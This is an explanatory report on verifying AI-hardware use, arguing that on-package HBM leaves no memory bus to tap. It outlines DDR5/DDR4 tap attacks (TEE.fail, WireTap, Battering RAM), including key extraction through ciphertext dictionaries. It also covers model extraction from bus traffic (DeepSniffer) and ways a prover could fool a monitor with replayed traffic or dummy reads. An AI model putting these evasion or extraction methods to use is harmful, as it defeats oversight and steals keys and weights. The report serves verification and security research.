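# Why on-package HBM prevents external memory-bus taps on AI accelerators

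## Why a monitor would want to see memory traffic

An AI accelerator, such as an Nvidia data-centre GPU or a Google TPU, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models. The numbers it works on are stored in separate memory chips. The memory bus is the set of wires that carries commands, addresses and data between the processor and those chips. In an ordinary server, the bus crosses a circuit board to plug-in memory modules, and someone with physical access and the right equipment can copy the traffic. Most leading accelerators instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory chips right beside the processor. The processor and HBM share a single sealed unit, called the package, and the memory bus never leaves it.

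This difference matters for AI verification, a young field that studies how one party could check another's claims about its use of AI hardware. The usual example is an agreement between rival states. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses an agreement that lets monitored chips run existing models but not carry out large-scale training, so inspectors need to tell the two activities apart. Researchers use "prover" for the party that operates the accelerators and makes claims about their use, and "verifier" for the party that checks those claims.

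### The prover and the verifier

The prover starts with most of the advantages. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), for instance, the prover controls the workload, the number formats and the clock speeds, while the verifier has only a power meter it trusts. The verifier cannot use the meter to confirm that the declared computation ran at all. The paper assumes it did and leaves the checking to other methods.

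In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that current accelerators are secure enough to keep a signed record of their own work, though they say features built into the chip would offer the clearest view of what it does. Hardware security features have a mixed record at best. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Designers also often have to trade security against speed, and flaws in finished silicon are hard to repair. They roughly estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

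Rival states face the further problem of who made the chip. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats any digital chip that a party did not make at home as untrustworthy to that party, even after inspection. It cites researchers who built a hidden flaw into a chip by changing only the chemical doping of the silicon, without adding circuitry or altering the layout. The change was nearly impossible to find, even under an electron microscope.

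A separate device that watches the accelerator from outside is appealing because its designers can keep it simple and the verifier need not trust anything the accelerator reports about itself. But the prover worries that a device with access to everything could also be used to steal model weights and customer data. Cankaya proposes that the device send the verifier only hashes, which are short fingerprints of the recorded data. The prover keeps the data, and when the verifier challenges a hash, the prover must produce the matching pieces inside a secured facility.

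### What memory traffic gives away

A monitor would want to watch the memory bus because an accelerator often has to move a neural network's data across it. A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer combines its input with weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. *A Configurable and Efficient Memory Hierarchy for Neural Network Hardware Accelerator* (2024) lists three kinds of data that an accelerator must store: features (the activations), weights and intermediate results. Together they often exceed the small memory on the processor, so the accelerator loads the part it needs from the larger memory outside, computes, and moves on to the next part. Designers cannot avoid these outside accesses, though each can use up to a hundred times the energy of an access on the processor.

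A rough calculation shows what this looks like from the bus. Take a language model with 60 gigabytes of weights that uses all of them for every word it generates. For Nvidia's H100, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a rate of about 3 terabytes per second between processor and HBM. One pass through the weights therefore takes at least 20 milliseconds. A monitor on the bus would see reads sweep across the same 60 gigabytes up to fifty times a second, with few writes among them. Training has a different signature, because it changes the weights: the accelerator now writes to addresses that it would only read when running a finished model, and it also stores gradients, the corrections that it applies to the weights. (The distinction is not watertight. A developer who trains a small set of added weights can leave the original 60 gigabytes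 untouched.)

The bus carries commands, addresses and data. The commands show whether the processor is reading or writing, and their timing shows how much it moves and when. The addresses show where in memory the data sits, and so when the processor returns to something it wrote earlier. The data signals carry the contents, which are usually the only part that encryption protects. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung et al., 2019) points out that off-the-shelf memory interfaces do not support encrypted addresses, because the memory chip would then need its own circuitry to decrypt them.

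Commands and addresses alone are quite informative. Most of the evidence comes from security researchers who wanted to steal model designs. In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) assumed an attacker who could see the type, address and time of each memory access on a GPU, but not the contents, and could also watch the link between the GPU and the main processor. A GPU runs a network as a long sequence of small programs called kernels. For each kernel, the researchers worked out how much data it read and wrote, and how many kernels lay between when a piece of data was written and when it was next read. The last measure helps show which layer feeds which.

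These measurements were ambiguous for single kernels, and the researchers mislabeled about 30% of kernels when they classified each one separately. They reconstructed architectures accurately by also using the order of the layers, which follow one another in a limited number of familiar sequences. Speech recognition similarly uses the surrounding sentence to identify an unclear word. *SparseLock* (2023) describes a simpler way to find a layer's dimensions. Layers run as loops, which produce regular rhythms in the traffic, and a Fourier transform (a standard method for finding the frequencies in a signal) reveals the size of each loop and therefore the dimensions of the layer. According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), an earlier attack on custom accelerators aimed to recover trained weights as well as network structure, even with everything in memory encrypted.

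These results do not carry straight over to verification. The networks were mostly image classifiers, far smaller than today's language models, and their owners were not trying to disguise them. A prover who knows about the monitor can add pointless reads, reorder work or make a forbidden job resemble a permitted one. Address patterns can still expose a careless false claim, but on their own they seem to be weak evidence against a determined prover.

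A monitor with access to a chip's memory could compare the contents with the workload that the operator declared, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In an audit described by Petrie and Aarne, the monitor takes snapshots of memory at random moments and stores their hashes. The developer later hands over full snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and input data that account for the changes between them. A false account would have to fit every snapshot, and the developer cannot know when the monitor will take one. Petrie and Aarne propose that the monitor be a guarantee processor, a small chip that outsiders can audit and that certifies facts about the accelerator's work.

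Even a complete record of bus traffic would not fully show what an accelerator is computing. Processors keep recently used data in on-chip caches, and Lee and colleagues stress that a request appears on the memory bus only when the cache cannot serve it. The monitor also sees physical locations in the memory chips, which it must translate into the addresses the software uses. Large models run across many accelerators, and Petrie and Aarne note that each one, viewed alone, may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication. A verifier would therefore also want to know what the accelerators send to one another.

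The main reason to monitor the memory bus is that it would make work inside a group of accelerators harder to hide. Cankaya doubts that a verifier needs to start there. He would record the network traffic in and out of the group, where requests and answers travel as text, and later re-run a random sample of the work on other hardware to check that the answers match. This approach depends on being sure that nothing enters or leaves the group by an unmonitored route. Memory probes are an optional extra in his design because they have to sit much closer to the hardware and cost more to install.

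### Packages, taps and two kinds of interposer

A package holds one or more dies (single pieces of silicon with circuits on them), protects them and connects them to the circuit board. Security engineers commonly treat the package as a boundary. Confidential computing uses hardware features to encrypt and isolate a workload so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Intel's SGX, one form of confidential computing, is designed on the assumption that the processor package can be trusted and that all hardware outside it, including the memory, is potentially hostile. *SecDDR* (2022), a design for protecting server memory, likewise addresses attacks on the wiring between chips but not attacks on circuits within a package. The boundary that keeps out snoopers also blocks a verifier, so moving the memory inside the package puts the most informative traffic out of the verifier's reach.

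A tap is any device that copies the signals on a link for a monitor. A passive tap does this without retransmitting the signal. The simplest one for optical cable is a splitter, two fused glass fibres that send part of the light down a second path. Cankaya likes it because an inspector can check it under a microscope and it contains no logic that could misbehave. But passive taps weaken the signal, and Cankaya lists their use on the fastest optical links as an open question. An active tap receives the signal and retransmits it, so it can clean up or block traffic but must keep pace with the link. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) combines both types in a proposed gateway for data-centre traffic.

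Engineers use the word "interposer" for two different objects, which causes a good deal of confusion here. In chip packaging, it means a silicon interposer, a slice of silicon that the manufacturer builds into the package to carry the wires between dies, including those between a processor and its HBM. In security research, it means a small circuit board inserted between a processor and its memory to copy the bus signals. "Tap board" is a clearer name for this second object, which anyone with access to a suitable server can add later. Lee and colleagues used one that fits between a memory module and its socket, with a chip that duplicates the command signals and passes them to an analyser.

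The terms "passive" and "active" add to the confusion because their meaning depends on the kind of interposer. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026), a packaging paper, calls a silicon interposer passive if it contains only wiring and active if it also contains logic. In Intel's discussion of attacks on its memory encryption, a passive interposer is a tap board that reads the bus, as in the WireTap attack, while the interposer in the Battering RAM attack actively redirects memory accesses. Intel (2025) also says that TEE.fail, an attack on newer DDR5 server memory, used a passive interposer. None of these attacks involved a silicon interposer, so they do not show that anyone can tap one.

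### Where a tap could go

Baker and colleagues divide the possible positions for a tap into two groups. One is at the level of the chip, where a tap would sit on the accelerator's connection to its HBM or on NVLink, Nvidia's link between accelerators. They judge tapping there very difficult because someone would have to replace or modify cutting-edge components that move terabytes per second. NVLink is also proprietary, and the HBM shares a package with the processor.

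A tap could also sit farther out, at the network cards, cables and switches that link servers, racks or larger groups. These links carry on the order of 100 gigabytes per second, their specifications are more open, and operators can swap parts more easily. Baker and colleagues consider the challenge less steep there, though still substantial. However, the tap would see less, because work that stays inside a server doesn't cross these links.

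Petrie and Aarne put the H100's bandwidth at about 3 terabytes per second for HBM, 900 gigabytes per second for NVLink and 128 gigabytes per second for PCIe, the general-purpose connection that leads towards the wider network. HBM carries more than twenty times as much as PCIe. Lee and colleagues calculated that logging all the data on one DDR4 server-memory bus would take about 18 gigabytes per second, roughly 1/160 of the H100's HBM rate. At 3 terabytes per second, a one-terabyte drive fills in a third of a second, so a monitor would have to sample the traffic or process it immediately. Interpreting the record is a separate difficulty. Baker and colleagues say that verifying, from tapped data, that a cluster ran only the code its operator declared is an unsolved problem.

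Money or a cooperative manufacturer might reduce the obstacles of speed and secrecy, but co-packaging leaves no exposed stretch of memory bus to which a tap could attach. The claim to test is that on-package HBM rules out external, non-destructive taps that could be fitted to many machines. Scale matters because Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of accelerators running for months, so a method that works once on a laboratory bench would not help a verifier much. The tap must also be non-destructive because the prover expects to keep using the hardware. Inspectors might cut open a few sample chips to check their design, but that would not show what the remaining chips are computing.

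On-package HBM can still be read without an external tap on the memory bus. Petrie and Aarne point out that Nvidia lets other devices read HBM over PCIe by direct memory access (DMA), in which one device reads another's memory without the main processor copying the data. A manufacturer could also build a monitor into the HBM stack. However, a DMA read passes through components that a skilled prover might tamper with, and a built-in monitor requires a new product.

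## DDR5 server memory: a bus that can be tapped

DDR5 is the current generation of plug-in memory for servers. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack in which they recorded encrypted traffic between server processors and DDR5 modules and used it to extract secret keys. They did this to test security features rather than to check claims about AI, but their work shows which physical features make a memory bus easy to tap, and so what a verifier loses when the memory moves inside the package.

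### The module and its slot

A memory module is a narrow circuit board, about 13 centimetres long, that carries rows of memory chips. It stands upright in a slot on the server's main board and connects through 288 metal contacts along its lower edge. A technician can replace it by hand.

*SecDDR* explains that each memory chip has only 4, 8 or 16 data lines, so several chips work in lockstep to form a wider bus. A DDR5 module has 64 data lines, split into two independent channels of 32, and server modules add a few more for error correction. The module's other contacts carry commands, addresses, clock signals, power and ground.

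At 5,600 million transfers per second, a common speed in recent servers, the 64 data lines of a DDR5 module carry 44.8 gigabytes per second. An Nvidia H100's HBM carries up to 3.35 terabytes per second, roughly as much as 75 such modules. HBM is faster mainly because it has far more data lines, over a thousand per stack, though each line is not much faster than one in DDR5.

### How a tap board copies the signals

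A tap board for a DDR5 module plugs into the memory slot and holds the module in a second slot on its upper edge. Signal Integrity Journal describes the commercial version, which engineers use to debug new servers. Signals travel from the main board through the tap board to the module. A small network of resistors and capacitors on the tap board diverts a little current from each monitored line into a cable. The cable leads to a logic analyser, which samples many lines at once and records whether each is high or low.

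The hard part is doing this without disturbing the memory. At 5,600 million transfers per second, each bit lasts about 180 picoseconds, and in that time a signal moves less than three centimetres along a circuit board. A few centimetres of added wire can therefore delay a signal by a whole bit, and wires of different lengths would make the bits of one transfer arrive at different times. Manufacturers match the wire lengths on the tap board, and the server corrects for the remaining delay at startup. The memory controller (the part of the processor that operates the memory) sends test patterns and adjusts its timing until it reads them back correctly, a process called training. With a tap board in the slot, the controller trains on the longer path and then works normally.

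Training cannot fully correct for electrical load. Every probe adds capacitance, which slows the signal's edges, and the many chips on a large module already load the bus heavily. The resistors and capacitors have to sit right on the line, because a longer side branch would reflect part of the signal back into it.

A designer can reduce these problems by copying fewer signals. FuturePlus' *Quick Review* describes boards that send only commands and addresses to the analyser and let the data lines run straight through to the module. The boards also halve the clock signal for the analyser, while the memory stays at full speed. These boards are attractive to a verifier because commands and addresses alone reveal a good deal about a neural network.

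### TEE.fail

TEE.fail attacks the confidential computing features of Intel server processors (SGX and TDX) and AMD server processors (SEV-SNP). SGX protects part of a program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that a cloud customer might rent. The processor encrypts protected data before it leaves the package, so a tap should capture only encrypted data. The processor also signs a report, in a process called attestation, to show a remote customer that the processor is genuine and that the customer's software is running under protection.

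Chuang, Seto and colleagues say in *Poster*, a conference summary of the attack, that they built their tap from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, compared with earlier estimates of around $170,000. The gap is real but a little misleading, because the higher figure was the purchase price of one powerful analyser. It comes from Lee and colleagues, who surveyed commercial equipment for an attack they published in 2020 and also listed other analysers that rented for $6,500 to $8,000 a month.

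The cheaper equipment was also much less capable. Chuang and colleagues could observe only one channel, but Intel requires at least eight modules, and therefore at least sixteen channels, to activate SGX or TDX.

They made up for this limit by controlling the rest of the machine. They worked out how the processor assigns addresses to modules, and changed the operating system so the data they wanted went over the channel they could see. They flushed the processor's caches to force that data onto the bus. They also controlled when the protected program ran, so the analyser recorded at the right moments. As CyberInsider notes, this took full administrator rights as well as physical access.

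What they recorded was ciphertext, the encrypted form of the data. It was informative because Intel and AMD use a deterministic form of encryption called AES-XTS. The ciphertext C depends on the key K, the physical address A and the original data P:

C = E(K, A, P)

This formula doesn't change from one write to the next, so the same value written twice to the same address looks the same on the bus. If a program stores a yes-or-no answer at a fixed address, an observer will see only two patterns there. Once they learn which one means "yes", they can read every later answer without the key.

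Chuang and colleagues used this weakness against ECDSA, a digital signature scheme that uses a new secret number k for each signature. The processor works through k a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to select an entry from a table of precomputed values. The researchers compiled a dictionary of ciphertexts for the table entries, then matched the traffic against it to recover k piece by piece.

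Anyone who knows k can calculate the private signing key. A signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

Here h is a hash of the signed message, n is a public constant and d is the private key. Rearranging gives d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n, so a single observed signature is enough.

On Intel machines, the stolen key belonged to a small Intel-signed program that both SGX and TDX attestation rely on. Intel's status check rated these machines fully up to date. With the key, the researchers could sign valid reports for software that ran without any protection.

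On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine. Neither of the two defences in place prevented this. OpenSSL's signing code keeps its timing and memory-access pattern independent of the secret, but the ciphertext the researchers read still depended on it. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding stops the cloud operator's software from reading encrypted memory, but it does not stop someone with a probe on the memory bus.

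#### The effect on Nvidia GPUs

TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's attestation for GPUs, but without tapping the GPU's HBM. A customer who wants to run an AI model confidentially needs assurance about both the GPU and the server processor that controls it. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys by tapping the server processor's DDR5 memory, which let them forge reports for that processor. For the GPU, they presented a report from a different computer as their own. The checks passed even though the workload ran unprotected.

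TEE.fail matters to a verifier because the prover in AI verification has physical access to its own servers and time to work on them. A signed report from one of those servers is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed before October 2025.

#### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 among the affected platforms, and says the research does not change the company's earlier position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations.

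This is reasonable if the customer trusts the data centre to keep intruders away from the machines, but it is little use when the data centre's operator is the suspect. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain projects, some of which accept any machine with a valid report, wherever it is. Some have since begun to check that the machine is in a secure cloud facility.

Intel told the researchers that a microcode update, which patches a processor's built-in instructions, could not change the encryption engine in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks because its encryption varied with every write. Intel discontinued that version, partly for performance reasons, and *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence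 that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and Membuster

Researchers had tapped DDR4, the previous generation of memory, in several ways before TEE.fail. The four attacks differ most in what the board did to the signals.

| Attack | Memory | Reported cost | What the board did | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster (2020) | DDR4 | Up to $170,000 for an analyser | Copied commands and addresses | Private data from a spell checker and a database |
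| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Copied encrypted data | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirected addresses | Access to SGX memory; broken SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Copied encrypted data | SGX and TDX attestation keys; signing keys from SEV-SNP |

WireTap, the direct forerunner of TEE.fail, came from researchers at the same two universities. They too matched ciphertext against a dictionary, and SecurityWeek reports that they slowed the memory traffic to collect it. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, puts the capture speed at 1,333 million transfers per second. Standard DDR4 runs at 1,600 to 3,200, so the researchers had to run the memory below its slowest standard speed.

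The Battering RAM board does not record anything, so the attack needs no logic analyser. This helps explain the board's low price, which KU Leuven puts at under 50 euros. The board passes signals through unchanged while the server starts up. Later, the attacker flips a switch and the board alters the address signals so that two different addresses lead to the same place in memory. The attacker can then reach protected data through an address that the processor does not protect. According to The Hacker News (2025), they can also corrupt encrypted data or replay an old copy of it. The board works only with DDR4, but SecurityWeek reports that the board's designers think a more advanced one could attack DDR5.

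In Membuster, Lee and colleagues used only the addresses on the memory bus, not the data. One of their targets was Hunspell, an open-source spell checker that stores its dictionary in memory and looks up each word of a document by reading a particular set of addresses. An observer with the same dictionary can work out which addresses belong to which word, and so reconstruct much of the document. The addresses were precise to 64 bytes, compared with 4,096 bytes for an earlier attack that relied on the operating system. In tests on an Intel processor, a single run leaked most of the sensitive data.

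Better encryption of the data would not have stopped Membuster, because the processor would still send the addresses unencrypted. A programmer can defend against it by making the sequence of memory accesses independent of the secret, but this slows the program considerably. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) includes this leak among the physical threats that designers of confidential machine learning should consider.

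### What made the bus easy to tap

All these attacks depended on a detachable connector. The researchers could insert a board without cutting a wire or opening a chip, then remove it and leave the server as it was. The slot also brings every signal to an accessible contact. When a processor and memory chip are joined by wires inside a package, even an attacker with excellent equipment has no slot in which to insert a board.

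The number of lines also affects whether a bus can be tapped. Keysight says engineers need to measure more than 100 signals on a DDR5 module or chip design, which a commercial analyser can do. The researchers needed fewer because they had to tap only one of a DDR5 module's two separate channels.

The signals are also easier to interpret because they follow a public standard. Different companies make processors and memory modules, so they have to agree on what each contact does and how each command looks. An analyser can recognise the command that opens a row of memory and the later command that reads a column within it, and combine the two into a location. The standard does not cover how the processor spreads its addresses across modules. Intel does not publish this mapping, so Lee and colleagues had to work it out by running test programs and watching the bus. Anyone who taps a different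 processor model may have to do the same.

Finally, the memory tolerated some interference. Memory training let the controller adapt to a longer signal path, and the WireTap researchers could lower the memory speed to suit their equipment. Lee and colleagues note that some servers let the operator lower it in the start-up settings. Manufacturers provide this flexibility because they must support modules of different sizes and speeds. Designers of a fixed connection inside a package have less reason to provide it.

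In Red Hot Cyber's *With 50 dollars and physical access to the server*, Battering RAM's designers suggest that future systems could resist attacks like theirs through stronger encryption or integrated memory, which leaves no physical access to the bus. On-package HBM already gives accelerators this kind of integrated memory.

### From attack to monitoring

Monitoring a DDR5 server is harder than extracting a key from one, so TEE.fail does not show that a verifier could do it for under $1,000 per server. An attacker can discard failed recordings and stop once a single successful one gives them the key. Monitoring requires a continuous and complete record from every module while the server runs at full speed, and the verifier must have reason to believe that the record is authentic.

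Speed is probably the easier requirement to meet. A prover will not accept a monitor that makes its servers much slower, so a verifier could not turn down the memory clock. FuturePlus' boards suggest it would not need to, at least for commands and addresses. Copying the data lines as well is more demanding, because eight modules at 5,600 million transfers per second could together produce about 358 gigabytes per second.

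Even commands and addresses fill storage quickly. Lee and colleagues calculated that a single DDR4 module would produce enough of them to fill 64 gibibytes in about 14 seconds. At that uncompressed rate, eight modules would produce more than 3 petabytes a day. One analyser they found could record for over an hour by streaming a compressed log to a 16-terabyte drive.

A monitor could avoid storing all of this by counting reads and writes to each region of memory as they pass, keeping only the totals, and saving short stretches of the full record at random. The totals might be enough to distinguish weights that the processor only reads from weights it keeps changing. Such a monitor would need custom electronics instead of a laboratory analyser, but there is no obvious physical reason it could not work.

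Covering all of a server's memory is harder. Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one channel in sixteen because they controlled the operating system and steered the interesting data to that channel. In AI verification, the prover controls the operating system and could keep such data off any tapped channel, so a verifier would need a tap board on every module. The verifier could still save effort by recording from only some of the boards, chosen secretly at random. The boards also raise each module and need cables, so they may not fit in a tightly packed server with air flowing over its memory.

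Controlling the software also helped the attackers in other ways that a verifier could not copy. Lee and colleagues modified a driver to learn which physical addresses belonged to the program they were watching. A verifier would have to get this information from the prover or infer it from the traffic. Attackers also forced data out of the caches, while a monitor captures only what reaches the bus in normal use. This limit may be tolerable for large AI models, whose weights do not fit in a cache, but a small computation could go undetected.

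Encryption hides the values on the data lines from a monitor, so a verifier could not compare the contents of memory with the workload that the prover declared. The dictionary method would not help much because, as Intel explains, it works on low-entropy data, meaning data with few likely values. AES-XTS encrypts 16 bytes at a time, enough for eight 16-bit weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list. The prover could switch encryption off for the monitor, but then the monitor could read the weights and any customer data that crossed the bus.

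Encryption leaves the commands, addresses, timing and volume of traffic visible. A monitor could also tell whether stored data had changed, because memory that nobody has rewritten returns the same ciphertext on each read. With deterministic encryption, so does memory rewritten with identical values. A verifier might use this to check that a model's weights stayed fixed without reading them, as long as the encryption key and the weights' location also stayed the same.

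A verifier would have to check that the recorded traffic is authentic, which the attackers did not need to do. Chuang and colleagues installed their own board, but a verifier's board would sit in the prover's building for months. The prover could unplug it, feed it recorded traffic from an innocent workload, or move the real work to a server without a board. Battering RAM adds another possibility, since a second board in the same slot could change the addresses before the monitor sees them. Tamper-evident seals and surprise inspections would help. The verifier could also have the server access memory in an unpredictable order and check that the same pattern appears on the bus. This would show that the module was connected at that moment, though it could not rule out additional memory elsewhere.

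The prover would also worry, because a board between the processor and its memory could do what the Battering RAM board does. The prover would want to inspect the verifier's design and confirm that the board can only read memory traffic.

These problems all appear solvable for DDR5, given enough engineering and a prover who agrees to the installation. But in a typical AI server, the DDR5 modules are attached to the host processor, which prepares data and sends instructions to the accelerators. A monitor there might capture a model's weights on their way to an accelerator, or training results on their way to storage. It would miss the repeated reads and writes between the accelerator, which does most of the computation, and its own memory.

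## Graphics memory soldered to the circuit board

Many graphics cards and a few AI accelerators use memory chips soldered to the circuit board beside the processor. These designs are harder to tap than plug-in DDR5 but easier than HBM. They have no slot for a tap board, but the memory bus still runs through the circuit board, so someone with the right tools can reach it.

The chips are either GDDR (graphics DDR) or LPDDR (low-power DDR). GDDR gets its bandwidth by sending data very fast over each wire. LPDDR, which was developed for phones and laptops, uses less energy but usually sends data more slowly over each wire.

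### How the bus crosses the board

A GDDR6 chip has 32 data pins, split into two independent channels. According to Micron's *GDDR6 Design Guide* (2018), each data line runs point to point, from the processor to a single memory chip. The designer of a GDDR board knows what is at the end of every wire and can run the lines much faster than those of a DDR5 bus, which has to work with modules of different sizes. Micron lists GDDR6 at up to 14 gigabits per second on each line, compared with 5.6 for DDR5 in a typical recent server.

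The wires run from the processor to memory chips on several sides of it, and some boards also have chips on the back. In what Micron calls a "clamshell" arrangement, two chips sit back to back on opposite faces of the board, and the processor treats them as one chip with twice the capacity.

Each chip connects to the board through small solder balls on its underside, which it covers once it is in place. Signal Integrity Journal's *How to Optimize Probing and Signal Access for DDR5 System Validation* describes soldering a probe to the balls as nearly impossible.

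### Fitting a tap under a memory chip

Engineers who debug new circuit boards face the same problem, and test-equipment companies sell them tap boards. Keysight's *DDR Probing for Physical Layer and Functional Testing* describes one, a thin adapter that fits between the memory chip and the circuit board. Its contacts match the chip's on both faces, and it brings the signals out to a surface where a logic analyser can connect. A technician desolders the memory chip, solders the adapter in its place and solders the chip on top. The procedure is reversible in principle, so it counts as non-destructive, but a mistake can ruin an expensive card.

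A technician could also tap the board's wiring directly. Fast signals run mostly on the inner layers of a board, but they pass between layers through small plated holes called vias, some of which reach the back surface. Unless another memory chip covers the via, a technician could solder a fine wire to it and pick up the signal. But the wire would act as a side branch and reflect part of the signal, so this method works poorly on the fastest lines.

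Commercial probing equipment is expensive. Test & Measurement Tips reported in 2015 that Keysight's kit for probing a soldered DDR4 chip started at $10,316, or $97,673 with the logic analyser.

Soldered graphics memory is harder to tap than DDR5 mainly because it is faster. At 12 gigabits per second, a bit lasts about 83 picoseconds, less than half as long as on the DDR5 bus, and the signal travels little more than a centimetre in that time. Much smaller amounts of delay, load and reflection from a tap are therefore enough to make the processor misread bits.

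Some graphics memory also leaves less room for voltage errors. GDDR6X sends two bits at a time using four voltage levels instead of two, as Micron explains in a technical brief. Four levels within the same voltage range are a third as far apart as two would be, so a smaller disturbance can turn one into another. The newer GDDR7 is even faster, and TweakTown's *Introspect ships the world's first GDDR7 memory test system* describes equipment that tests it at up to 40 gigabits per second.

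Introspect Technology (2025), which makes that equipment, says it is "not uncommon" for a fast memory interface to stop working completely when someone installs a tap board under the chip. The company was advertising tap boards that it says avoid the problem, so it had a reason to stress how badly other boards perform. But Keysight warns in a manual for its own LPDDR4 tap boards that the board becomes part of the system it measures and that the achievable speed varies between systems.

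The processor can compensate for some of this. As with DDR5, a GDDR6 controller runs a training step that sets the voltage threshold for each data pin separately. GDDR6 chips can also return a checksum for each burst of data, so the operator could check whether a tap was causing errors.

A monitor could avoid the fastest lines by copying only the command and address lines. In GDDR6 these run at a quarter of the data rate, or 3 gigabits per second when the data lines run at 12, which is slower than the DDR5 data lines that commercial analysers already record. Each chip has 24 of these slower lines, so a card with twelve chips would have 288. Copying them all would be laborious, but it looks feasible.

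### DeepSniffer

*DeepSniffer*, a paper by Hu, Liang and colleagues for the ASPLOS computer architecture conference in March 2020, is the main study of what traffic on such a bus reveals. It extends their 2019 work on extracting neural networks from GPUs.

One study considered a GPU with GDDR5 memory and compared two attackers. The first picks up electromagnetic emissions and learns only how long each kernel runs and how much data it reads and writes. The second, as in the 2019 work, taps the memory bus and PCIe and also sees the memory addresses. An attacker can get kernel timings from PCIe, which carries a control message when a kernel starts and another when it finishes.

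DeepSniffer reconstructs a network in three steps. It first infers the order of the layers from the kernels' traffic, much as in the 2019 work. Besides the volumes read and written, it uses each kernel's running time and ratio of input to output. Hu and colleagues built this part using 8,500 randomly generated networks, then tested it on well-known ones.

The next step finds which layers feed which. When a finished model runs, the GPU only reads the weights, but it writes activations to memory and later reads them back. So if layer i reads from an address that an earlier layer j wrote to, j's output must feed into i:

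ReadSet(i) ∩ WriteSet(j) ≠ ∅

One shared address is enough to show a connection, so the method still works when the GPU's cache absorbs some of the traffic.

The last step estimates the size of each layer, starting from ReLU layers, which replace negative numbers with zero. On the GPU that Hu and colleagues used, more than 98% of these layers' reads missed the cache and went to memory, so the volume read is almost exactly the size of the layer's input. Neighbouring layers must have matching sizes, so their sizes can be estimated too. The estimates were up to 98% accurate for most types of layer. DeepSniffer partly guessed finer details, such as the size of a convolution filter, by picking at random from the combinations that fit.

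Hu and colleagues scored each predicted layer sequence by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct it, then dividing by the true number of layers. A score of 0.04 means about four corrections per hundred layers.

| Network | Information available | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Volumes and timing | 0.017 |
| AlexNet | Volumes and timing | 0.020 |
| ResNet34 | Volumes, timing and addresses | 0.040 |
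| ResNet152 | Volumes, timing and addresses | 0.068 |
| NASNet-large | Volumes, timing and addresses | 0.144 |

In a further attack, Hu and colleagues used copies of a reconstructed ResNet18 to design altered images that would make the original network give a chosen wrong answer. The attack succeeded 75.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% to 25.5% when they used unrelated network designs.

Hu and colleagues' experiment does not show that anyone can tap a GDDR bus. They ran the networks on an Nvidia K40, a data-centre GPU from 2013, and used its built-in performance counters to "emulate" bus snooping. The counters supplied the kernel timings and the volumes of data read and written. In describing the set-up, they mention no physical probe and do not explain where the address traces came from. They call bus snooping practical and low-cost, but one of the toolkits they cite, HMTT, was designed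 for plug-in DDR memory.

A real tap would miss or misread some traffic. Hu and colleagues partly addressed this by adding random noise to the measurements. As the noise rose from 5% to 30%, the average error rate rose from 0.08 to 0.16. That is encouraging for a verifier with imperfect equipment, but a prover trying to mislead the monitor would use a better disguise than random noise. Hu and colleagues suggest needlessly writing and re-reading data so that unrelated layers appear connected.

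The method may also work less well on today's models. DeepSniffer finds the connections between layers because activations overflow the GPU's cache, which is only 1.5 megabytes on a K40 but 32 megabytes on Intel's newest data-centre GPU. A language model generating text for a single user passes only tens of kilobytes between layers for each word, which could easily stay in the cache. A monitor would then detect the weights being read from memory but might detect little that shows how the layers connect.

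Later studies have mostly interpreted traffic in new ways or looked for it in new places. *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) infers the boundaries and dimensions of layers from how heavily an accelerator uses its memory over time. This is useful for verification because a monitor can measure the volume of traffic without decoding every address. *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction* (2022) looks for clues to a model's architecture in unified memory, which lets a GPU and the main processor share one set of addresses. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) adapts bus snooping to specialised chips that reuse data in fixed patterns.

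### Accelerators without HBM in late 2026

GDDR is standard on gaming cards and appears on some of Nvidia's less expensive data-centre cards, such as the L40S. A few companies have recently designed accelerators for large language models around GDDR or LPDDR, mainly for inference (running trained models).

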